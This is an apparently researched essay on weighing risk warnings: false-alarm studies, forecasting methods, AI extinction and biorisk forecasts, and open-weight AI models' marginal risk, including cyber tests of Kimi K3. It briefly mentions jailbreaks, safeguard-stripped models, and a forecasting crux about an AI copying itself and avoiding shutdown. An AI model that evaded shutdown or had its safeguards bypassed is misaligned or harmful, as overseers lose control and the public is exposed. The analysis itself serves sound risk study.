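The four false positives were a US requirement that manufacturers label saccharin as a possible cause of cancer, a US vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976, the long reluctance to approve irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a blight returned. Hansen and colleagues concluded that concern about false positives was not a reasonable argument against precaution.

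The four false alarms among the 88 cases don't imply that 5% of warnings in general are false, because the study included only cases that somebody had already called false alarms. It also sets aside alarms that regulators ignored, such as the one about the MMR vaccine, although an official who has to judge warnings would want to count that one as false.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) argued in *Regulatory False Positives* that the team had labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. In some cases, he said, the team had treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as the true value, and in others it had mistaken a statistical association for a cause. Such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why the team found so few false positives.

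The share of false alarms depends on how the cases are classified. Hansen and Tickner considered 32 cases settled, 28 as real risks and 4 as false alarms, which makes one in eight a false alarm. If half of the 32 unsettled risks also turned out not to exist, the share would be 20 out of 64, or 31%. If half of the 28 risks classed as real did not exist either, it would be 34 out of 64, or 53%. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but they stand by their finding that genuine false positives are rare.

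Hansen and Tickner's standard of proof also makes false positives hard to find. For example, it is much easier to show that a substance causes cancer than that it does not, and they mention that the international agency that classifies carcinogens had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. The study shows that many of the critics' favourite examples were weak, but Cox seems right that it cannot show that false alarms are rare.

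Even if regulators acted on few false alarms, that may be because they were slow to act. Hansen and Tickner themselves say that American and European rules make swift precaution difficult. A government that began to act on weaker evidence would presumably make more mistakes, so a low rate in the past does not justify lowering the standard. Practice also varies. Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, examined 15 European Union laws and rulings and found that the amount of evidence needed to justify precaution was poorly defined.

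### A mistaken alarm that may have been a good decision

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, but no pandemic came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when the government suspended the programme because of a possible link to a rare neurological disease.

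Hansen and Tickner count this as a false positive but doubt that it was an overreaction, given what scientists knew and how many people could have died. One of the government's advisers had suggested a more limited precaution, which was to make the vaccine and store it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. According to the minutes, the advisory committee never really discussed the idea. The head of the Center for Disease Control thought distribution would take too long. That had happened in 1957, when a pandemic arrived early and only about a quarter of the vaccine had been used.

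But there were also early signs that the virus was mild. When British researchers deliberately infected six volunteers, only four developed symptoms, all of them minor. The government's scientists knew of this result, and it strengthened the case for storing the vaccine.

### A fairer sample

The best starting point for estimating a false-alarm rate is a list of warnings compiled before anyone knew which were valid. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used such a list, the 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless described in a 1977 book. Decades later, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book of that name. That is a false-alarm rate of 42%, although with so few cases the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 59%.

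Mazur also looked for early differences between the valid and mistaken warnings. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. Warnings were less reliable when other health scares were already in the news. The amount of publicity a warning received was unrelated to whether it was true. Important exceptions included Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT, which came from a writer working outside any research institution and reached a public already alarmed by other scares.

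Mazur's finding is discouraging for security warnings, since most come from government officials. But it may not apply to them, because intelligence officials often have evidence that scientists cannot see, whereas health officials in the 1960s seldom did.

Other differences make it hard to apply any false-alarm rate from health to security. Adversaries, unlike chemicals, may change their behaviour to get round a regulation. Researchers can follow thousands of people who have used a sweetener, while a wartime attack on a phone network might happen once or never. By the standard Hansen and colleagues used, the warnings about Huawei and H5N1 would still count as unsettled, and most security warnings probably would too.

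*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) describes surveys of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated the chance that various statements were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they considered 90% likely were true only 57% of the time, and those they considered 10% likely were true 32% of the time. The officials were therefore too confident both when they believed a statement and when they doubted it, but more so when they believed it.

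These were quick answers to a survey, and formal analysis may be better. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit found that its analysts were not confident enough. So when an official says a threat is 90% likely, it matters whether the number comes from a first impression or from a unit that tracks how accurate its forecasts are.

### The Cassandra coefficient

Richard Clarke, a former head of counter-terrorism at the White House, and R. P. Eddy, who runs a business intelligence firm, proposed a method for picking out sound warnings in their book *Warnings* (2017). They named it the *Cassandra coefficient* after the princess in Greek myth who foresaw disasters but could not persuade anyone to believe her. The Washington Times (2017) explains that it has 24 factors in four groups, and that the user rates each group as high, medium, low or absent. In an interview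 with Big Think, Clarke described what to look for in each:

- The person who warns should be a recognised expert who relies on data and feels personally responsible for raising the alarm. Such people have typically never predicted a disaster before, and many become strident when others ignore them.
- Critics of a sound warning tend to dismiss it without showing that the data are wrong. Some may be in the pay of an industry.
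- The audience may have other plans, may not understand the science, or may be so large that nobody is clearly responsible for acting.
- The issue itself may be complex, may seem absurd, may require enormous changes, or may concern something that has never happened before.

Clarke considers the person the most important of the four factors. Clarke and Eddy reject any formula for the "coefficient" and rely on the analyst's subjective judgement of the factors, as Garber (2017) points out in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*.

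The method confuses whether people are likely to ignore a warning with whether the warning is likely to be right. A busy president with other plans may ignore a true warning, but would ignore a false one for the same reason. Likewise, a predicted event that has never happened before may be a disaster that experts have overlooked, or it may be imaginary.

A factor is evidence that a warning is right only if it is more common among true warnings than among false ones. Suppose 90% of the people who correctly warned of disasters were experts with data. If only 30% of the people who gave false warnings were also experts with data, the likelihood ratio is 3. If 80% were, the ratio is about 1.1, and having expertise and data is almost no evidence that a warning is right. Finding out which figure is closer to the truth requires studying the people who were wrong as well as those who were right.

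Clarke and Eddy mostly studied warnings that had already proved right. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke wrote that the project began with the observation that investigations after a disaster often turn up an expert who saw it coming. Their cases included Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernard Madoff's fraud. A reader replied that anyone could start a blog predicting an economic slump for every major city in the world and would be right about a few of them.

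Selection can also make successful warnings look better than they were. Professor Meyer of the War Studies Department at King's College London asked whether governments had really ignored so many timely, high-quality warnings of war, or whether the literature exaggerated how good the warnings were (research described in King's College London, *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded*).

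There seems to be no published test of the coefficient on warnings that failed. The closest is an informal attempt in Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), by an investor who blogs about forecasting. The blogger says the book gives only a little attention to failed warnings, such as the 1970s prediction of mass famines. Applying the coefficient to the warnings about Madoff, one of the book's own examples, the blogger rated the person who warned as high but the warning and the critics as low, and would have given the case somewhat low priority. On several other warnings, the blogger's answer was a firm "maybe". One person's ratings prove little, but if users can disagree this much, the result depends heavily on who applies the method.

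Clarke's most useful suggestion is to look at how the person giving the warning behaves. He told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that people with sound warnings had given their data to other experts and "said, prove me wrong", according to MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*. An official can check whether someone has done this, and the other experts' replies are also evidence. Dorothy Denning's survey of criminal cases involving encryption came close to meeting this test. The 2012 report on Huawei could not meet it in public because some of its evidence was secret.

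Denning would also have scored well on expertise and use of data, but those scores would not have shown that criminals would avoid the Clipper chip. One of the 24 factors is whether a response is available, which is different from whether that response would reach the people who pose the threat.

### Five disputes compared

The five disputes over openness suggest some questions that bear more directly on the restriction. One is how specific the warning was, since people can only check a specific claim. The intelligence scholar Erik Dahl, whose work the CIA's *Constructing Cassandra* reviews, argues that the problem before both Pearl Harbor and the attacks of September 2001 was a lack of specific intelligence. He rejects Wohlstetter's view that the problem at Pearl Harbor was picking out the signals from the noise.

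| Dispute | How specific was the mechanism? | Was the item available elsewhere? | Could the restriction reach its target? | What could people check early? | Could openness be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China trade, 2000 | Vague about military power, specific about factories moving | Largely: China was joining the WTO anyway | Barely for the army, partly for factory investment | Tariff gaps by industry, firms' investment plans | Yes in law, but at a high price once firms relied on Chinese parts |
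| Satellites, 1998 | Specific: advice on failed launches would improve rockets and perhaps missiles | Yes for satellites, less so for the advice | Yes for advice, but it also hit sales to allies | Launch records, breaches of licensing rules | Sales could stop, but nobody could take back advice |
| Huawei and ZTE, 2012 | Fairly specific about access, but with no published incident | China had other ways to spy, probably fewer to shut down a network | Yes: the buyers were American carriers | How many carriers were installing the equipment, but not hidden flaws | Yes, slowly and for about $5 billion |
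| Encryption, 1993 | Specific: police with a warrant could not read messages | Yes: foreign products and free software | Hardly: criminals could avoid Clipper | Blocked investigations, foreign products on sale | Not for software that people had already copied |
| H5N1 papers, 2011 | Fairly specific: the methods could help someone make a dangerous virus | Partly: the methods were not new | Perhaps for outsiders, not for trusted insiders | Whether virologists could work out the missing details | No |

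The most useful features were whether the item was available elsewhere and whether the restriction could reach its target. Both affect how much harm a restriction would prevent, and therefore the threshold for acting. People could have judged both fairly well at the time. A trade association counted the foreign encryption products within two months of the Clipper announcement, and anyone who read the satellite law in 1998 could see that it covered sales to allies.

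A specific mechanism was a less helpful sign that a warning was sound. It makes a warning easier to test, but does not make the proposed restriction more likely to work. The warning about encryption was among the most specific, and Clipper still failed. The report on Huawei described no actual incident, but ending subsidies for the equipment in 2012 would have been cheap.

People could also see roughly which steps would be hard to undo, but not how much undoing them would cost. For example, Congress's first budget for replacing the Huawei and ZTE equipment was far too small.

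Other things became clear only later. In 1993 nobody could have known how long strong encryption would take to become the default, or how far hacking would make up for the access investigators lost to it. In 2000 forecasters did not know how much Chinese imports would surge or how China's leadership would change. It would be unfair to criticise either side for missing these things, and risky to assume that future forecasters will do better.

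In all five disputes the threat was at least partly real, and the harder questions were whether openness made it worse and whether the restriction would help. Officials still can't assume that threats of this kind are real, because a sample of famous disputes will contain few unfounded warnings. A warning with no plausible threat behind it seldom leads to years of argument. The unfounded claim that China had recovered American encryption technology from a crashed rocket, for example, is now mostly forgotten.

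Five disputes are also far too few to validate any rule. A feature that has nothing to do with whether a restriction was justified, and is present by chance in half of all cases, would still match the right answer in all five disputes one time in 32. Someone who tried 24 such features, the number of factors in the Cassandra coefficient, would have a 53% chance of finding at least one that matched perfectly. The right answer is still in doubt for the H5N1 papers and for the full Huawei removal programme. Hindsight may also affect which features people choose to compare.

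A proper test would begin, as Mazur's did, with a list made before the outcomes were known. Researchers could take every warning in a year's congressional hearings on export controls, including those that nobody followed up. People who had seen only the documents of the time would score each warning on features such as availability and reach. The researchers would then compare the scores with what happened. They would have to leave out famous cases such as Huawei, because scorers who recognised them would already know part of the outcome.

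## Can forecasters test a dissent before the main event?

Even with a good study of past warnings, an official would know only how often warnings of a certain kind come true. To judge a particular warning, the official needs *leading indicators*, observable events that should come early if the warning is right and are less likely if it is wrong.

### Turning a warning into an indicator

Two sides that want to use an indicator have to agree on an event and a date. They also have to say how likely the event is if the warning is right and if the warning is wrong, because those two probabilities determine how much the result should change anyone's belief.

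The encryption dispute nearly had such a test. In 1997, Denning and Baugh forecast growth that would have taken the number of computer cases in which American police encountered encryption to between about 840 and 4,000 a year by 2000. Suppose both sides had agreed to count the cases in 2000. They might have given an 80% chance of more than 800 cases if encryption was going to do serious damage to law enforcement, and a 20% chance if it was not. A count above 800 would then favour the warning by 4 to 1, and a lower count would favour the other side by the same ratio. An official who initially thought serious damage 30% likely would move to 63% after a high count and to 10% after a low one.

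This official should expect a high count with a probability of 38% (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2). The average of the two possible new beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, is the original 30%, so a possible rise in belief has to be balanced by a possible fall. A dissenter is not using the count as a test if they would feel vindicated by a high count but would explain away a low one by saying that criminals had got better at hiding.

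A badly chosen date can make a good indicator misleading. If the count of computer cases had stayed low for as long as the wiretap figures did, the official would have marked the warning down to 10% only because it was early. A better indicator would have been whether police failed to read the messages in a tenth of wiretaps within, say, ten years of encryption becoming the default. It would have taken longer to produce a result, but it would have tested Denning's claim rather than the speed at which encryption spread.

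The two sides also need to forecast over the same period. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues note in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that people tend to underestimate how fast risk adds up. A 1% chance each year amounts to 63% over a century if the years are independent, so someone who says "1%" for a year and someone who says "63%" for a century may agree.

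### Which indicators are worth watching?

An alarming event is informative only if it would change a forecaster's estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a woman who sees a 3% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe and a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030. If she would still say 3% after such an attack, the attack has no value as an indicator for her.

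Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, measure the value of an indicator by how much uncertainty it should remove on average. They express uncertainty in bits, from 0 when someone is certain to 1 when both answers seem equally likely. If p is the present belief, q the chance that the event happens, and p₁ and p₀ the beliefs after it does or does not, the value is

H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)]

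where H is the uncertainty that goes with each belief. In the encryption example, uncertainty starts at 0.881 bits and would average 0.645 after the count, so the count is worth 0.236 bits.

Real indicators are usually much weaker. Dai and colleagues asked eight AI models to propose questions that would be answered within a month and help answer 293 larger questions. They then measured how far betting-market prices moved when each answer arrived. The best model's questions averaged 0.016 bits of information, against 0.007 for moments picked at random and 0.129 for the best moments in hindsight. Newer models have since come out and may do better.

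Small differences in a question's wording had a large effect on how much market movement it captured. One market was on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. One model's question was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and it captured a market movement of 0.135 bits. Another model's question was whether police would arrest and charge one. The charges came four days after the arrests, when the market had already absorbed the news, and the market moved by only 0.002 bits.

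### Does a good record on small questions earn trust on large ones?

Goldman thought track records might be an outsider's best evidence about an expert. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a way to check whether this holds for warnings of disaster. Its 169 participants were *superforecasters*, who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. They answered short-run questions as well as questions about catastrophes by 2100.

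By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had given to the outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

| Measure | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
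| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The four results are far from independent, because one surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, is probably the main reason for all of them. If they were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' picture of AI progress. If that one surprise fully explains all four, the combined ratio is only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Either way, the evidence concerns how fast AI improves, so a person could accept all of it and still think that people will keep very capable AI under control.

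The experts did worse on clean energy. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts had expected faster technical change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for hydrogen. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions.

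Forecasters' accuracy on these three-year questions had almost no correlation with how worried they were about the long-run risk of extinction. An official therefore can't settle a dispute over a distant catastrophe by adopting the estimate of whoever has done better on three-year questions.

There are several possible reasons. The participants differed little in skill, and 38 questions are few for telling them apart. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) recommends at least 100 for identifying the best forecasters. Many of the questions also concerned unlikely events or slow trends, and individuals failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. Such questions favor people who expect little to happen, including anyone who dismisses every warning out of habit.

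A forecasting record may be better evidence when it covers the same subject as the warning. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 25 years. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on topics where expertise had not helped in the short run. The samples were small and the forecasters had been rushed, so these results are only weak evidence that a good short-run record on nuclear proliferation is some reason to trust a longer forecast about it.

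Some people would still prefer the superforecasters to the experts on disasters. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that people who are too pessimistic about catastrophes are more likely to become experts on them, while nothing similar draws excessive optimists into forecasting contests. This is a good reason to suspect that experts' estimates are too high, but the AI results show that the superforecasters were biased in the other direction.

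### Twenty-two people look for a question that would change their minds

The tournament left a wide gap between the people most and least worried about AI, so in 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought some of them together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes this *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work jointly to find out why. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by staff at the study's funder and by people in the effective altruism movement, so they did not represent AI researchers in general.

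At the start, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median member of the concerned group put it at 25%. Over eight weeks, the sceptics typically spent 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31. Participants read, held debates and proposed *cruxes*, which are questions that will be answered by 2030 and whose answers should change somebody's estimate for 2100. To score a crux, a participant had to estimate the chance of the event it concerned, and the chance of catastrophe if that event did or did not happen.

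For example, suppose a sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% finds an event that has a 20% chance of happening. The sceptic would raise the estimate to 3.4% if the event happened and lower it to 0.4% if it did not. That sceptic thinks the event is about three and a half times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, but would still be more than 96% confident after the event that no catastrophe was coming.

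One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a model that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics, who mostly distrusted theoretical arguments, would worry more if they saw this demonstrated, while the concerned group would worry less if years passed without a demonstration. But participants' own figures implied that the answer would narrow the gap of 22.7 percentage points between the groups by only 1.2 points on average, or about 5%.

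By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The debate caused little of even that small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were giving AI risk more attention.

To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 208. Four independent findings that each favoured the warning by 4 to 1 would be enough, since their combined ratio would be 256. No single crux came close to 208, so a government that wants to settle such a dispute should follow several indicators that test different parts of the argument.

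Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding alone does not explain their disagreement. Much of it was about timing. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. If the sceptics are right, there is much more time to wait and learn.

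Participants also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds by 2030. That is sensible if the peers respond to new facts, but it could also start an information cascade.

A policymaker may not need the two groups to agree. If a safety measure is worth taking at any probability above 0.1%, both groups' estimates justify it, and several sceptics found their own low estimates worrying. The disagreement matters only for measures that would be justified at 20% but not at 0.12%.

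Such collaborations seldom produce a winner in other fields either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed 29 scholars from 13 completed collaborations. About 34% said somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. The sample excluded projects that collapsed halfway, so the true success rate is probably lower.

### Forecasts of biological risk

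The institute applied conditional forecasts to a more specific warning in 2025, that AI would help people cause an epidemic. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert gave these figures:

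| Condition | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards in place | 0.4% |

One safeguard was to keep the weights of the leading models closed and protect the models against *jailbreaks*, tricks that make a model ignore its safety rules. The other was to legally require companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders. Together they would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). For an epidemic that killed 100,000 people, that would save an average of 850 lives a year. The experts judged closed weights and protection against jailbreaks together, so the forecast does not isolate the effect of closing the weights.

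The numbers are rough. Oddly, forecasters expected a greater risk if AI passed a written test than if it actually enabled half of non-experts to make a virus. A conditional forecast also differs from a causal estimate. Karger, Monrad and colleagues point out in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) that a forecaster might expect more COVID-19 deaths in a year with a mask mandate while believing that mandates save lives, because governments impose them when many people are dying. Likewise, the 1.5% may partly reflect everything else AI could do by the time it passed the virology test.

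Most participants expected AI to reach that standard after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the virologists by April 2025, so by the experts' own figures, the estimate for 2028 should have risen to about 1.5%. Yet when the institute later surveyed a different group, the median forecast for a similar event was again 0.3%. The two groups answered slightly different questions, so no one was necessarily inconsistent, but the result is a reason to doubt that experts will revise their forecasts as much as they say they will.

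That later survey accompanied a direct test of the warning. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to try laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. About half could use the internet, and the rest could also use AI models from the summer of 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results.

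The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, or about five people and four people. Virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%, though with such small groups their lead could be partly luck.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from AI, but it is strong evidence against the large benefit that forecasters expected. It also partly offsets the virology test result. AI could answer experts' questions much earlier than forecasters thought, but it did not yet give novices the practical skill to use that knowledge. Critics of the H5N1 board had stressed this lack of practical skill as the barrier.

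Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of opinion narrowed. The forecasters also said in advance how a new trial would change their estimates. If it found that 25% of the AI group succeeded, against 5% of the internet group, the median would rise to 0.7%. This makes the trial a leading indicator, because its result could count for or against the warning. But AI models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025, so the result will be a poor guide to present risk unless somebody repeats the trial with newer models.

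### Answers that are surprisingly popular

Some questions about a warning, such as how much harm a restriction prevented, never get a clear answer. Some methods are designed to draw more information from a group's opinions on such questions without waiting for an outcome.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. When they asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who knew that the capital is Harrisburg said no and expected to be in the minority. More people therefore said no than the group had predicted, so the method chose the correct answer even though most people said yes.

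A panel could use the same method on a paper that might be dangerous to publish. Suppose the members know that 90% of them would call a safe paper safe, and that 60% would call a dangerous one safe. They don't know which kind they have, so on average they predict that somewhere in between, perhaps 80%, will vote "safe". If only 60% do, the method selects "dangerous" despite the majority, because "safe" received fewer votes than predicted.

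In tests on 490 questions with known answers, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. One set of questions was about artwork prices. Everybody knows that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once per voter, so majorities hardly ever recognised an expensive work. Choosing the surprisingly popular answer corrected much of this bias. A consensus for openness may have the same flaw, since every expert knows that most new technologies turn out fairly harmless.

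Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when people's evidence is incomplete or misleading, and that voters can manipulate it. Suppose 30 of 100 experts vote "dangerous", and all 100 honestly predicted 35 such votes. The method selects "safe" because "dangerous" received fewer votes than predicted. But if the 30 dissenters had all pretended to expect no such votes, the average prediction would have fallen to 24.5, and "dangerous" would have won. Paying people for accurate predictions makes this manipulation less tempting.

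Secret evidence is a harder problem. Suppose 3 members of a 100-person panel have read a classified file that proves the danger, and 10 others vote "dangerous" out of general caution. If the panel predicted 10 "dangerous" votes, the actual total of 13 would be only slightly higher, and ordinary prediction errors could hide the gap. If the panel assumed that the three members would vote "dangerous" whatever the file contained, it would predict 13, and the secret evidence would produce no gap.

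The method also selects an answer, not a probability. If a release has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, the best answer to "Will it cause a disaster?" is no, even if a restriction would be worthwhile at anything above 1%. An official should instead ask whether the chance is above 1%, although Prelec and colleagues did not test the method on such questions.

### Forecasting each other's forecasts

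*Reciprocal scoring* produces probabilities. Two separate teams of forecasters with strong records answer the same questions, and each forecaster earns more the closer they come to the other team's median. A forecaster who expects the other team to look carefully for the truth does best by doing the same.

For instance, the teams might estimate the chance of harm if a technology stays open and if a government restricts it immediately. If one team's medians are 3% and 1%, a member of the other team who answered 4% for openness would be off by one point and receive a penalty of 1, while someone who answered 8% would be off by five points and receive a penalty of 25. The difference of 2 percentage points between the medians is an estimate of how much risk the restriction would remove, which nobody could measure directly.

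Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 members of the public, using ten questions that would be answered within a month. People rewarded for matching a panel of superforecasters were about as accurate as people rewarded for being right, and more accurate than people with no incentive. On a stricter measure, the first group did slightly worse than those rewarded for being right. The researchers also had two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimate how many lives various American policies against COVID-19 would save.

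The method depends on forecasters' expectations of each other. If everyone expects the other team to guess lazily, lazy guesses will match and earn the prize. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers. And if both teams share a bias, forecasters will earn more by repeating it than by correcting it.

Private information is also a problem, and Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them will miss it, but none of them can find a classified file. An official who has read one and believes the risk is 20%, but expects the other team to say 2%, would expect a penalty of 324 for reporting 20% and none for reporting 2%. Organisers could put people with clearance on both teams, though any mistake in the file would then mislead both.

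Forecasters have less incentive to be careful about rare events. When the dispute is whether a risk is 0.1% or 1%, the score penalizes a tenfold error less than a hundredth as much as answering 60% when the other team says 50%. Yet the decision to restrict could depend on which number is right. A score based on the ratio between the forecasts would help. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, think the method could be very valuable even if it improves forecasts only one to five years ahead.

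A single probability may also hide how little the experts know. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. One of its six sides has a star and three others might, so the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. An official would need to find out more about the three uncertain sides only if the threshold for acting fell inside that range.

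## Do openly released AI models add danger?

The dispute over open AI models first became prominent in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release it in full. The company had trained the model to predict the next word in text from about 8 million web pages, and it could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam, so it published only a small version, with less than a tenth of the full model's 1.5 billion parameters. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

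### Was GPT-2 a false alarm?

OpenAI used the delay to study the risk. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible GPT-2's writing was. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August and 6.07 for the one released in May, so releasing the full model added little to what anyone could already do. By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Meanwhile, two Brown University graduates had built and published their own copy of the full model, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

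People who call the episode an overreaction point to that copy and to how often GPT-2 became incoherent after a few paragraphs. Some accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Defenders reply that waiting was a precaution that did little harm, since few researchers urgently needed the model, and that OpenAI learned something from it.

The full GPT-2 model has been public for seven years without any known large-scale harm, which is good evidence that the fears about it were exaggerated. But delaying its release did little harm and provided useful information, so the delay looks more like warranted caution than overreaction. Its most harmful effect may have been to make later warnings less credible, because GPT-2 became a standard example of a false alarm. Some of the fears were also just early. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals now use AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail.

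### How to estimate what openness adds

The Cornell ratings compared each version of GPT-2 with the one already available. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a general test of marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning the harm those people could do without open models.
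3. Describe the existing defences against that harm.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Work out how easily people could defend themselves against whatever open models add.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to published research and found the research insufficient to estimate the marginal risk for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. That is different from finding that the risk was small, though people on both sides have sometimes confused the two.

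Suppose criminals would carry out 100 serious AI-assisted break-ins a year using closed models and other tools, and 130 if they also had a certain open model. The open model adds 30 break-ins, even if the criminals use it in all 130. If defenders could use it to prevent 20 break-ins they would otherwise have missed, the net increase is 10. If they could prevent 40, releasing the model makes people safer. An official who only counts attacks involving open models cannot tell whether the release increased or reduced the total number of break-ins.

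The evidence that openly released models add danger is already fairly strong for one kind of harm, synthetic child sexual abuse material. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making it. Offenders had other ways to make such images before, but a closed service can block requests and ban users, and nobody can do that with a copy on a private computer. The developer can't withdraw that copy either, whereas OpenAI was able to withdraw an update to its closed model GPT-4o in 2025 after outside testers found that it encouraged self-harm.

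The result of a marginal-risk test also depends on the baseline. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up. Suppose that each of ten releases raises the yearly chance of a major attack by 0.2 percentage points compared with the model before it. Each release assessed separately would show a small increase, but together they add 2 percentage points. A developer deciding whether to publish the tenth model should use 0.2, because it cannot withdraw the other nine. A government writing a rule for the next ten releases should use 2.

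### What the tests of 2026 found

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI offered its model Kimi K3 through its own service, 11 days before it planned to publish the weights. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used the interval to test how well the model could carry out cyberattacks. They reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

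One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working *exploits*, programs that use a flaw to attack a computer. The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| | GLM-5.2, the best earlier open model | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Much higher |
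| Flaws on which the model gained full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

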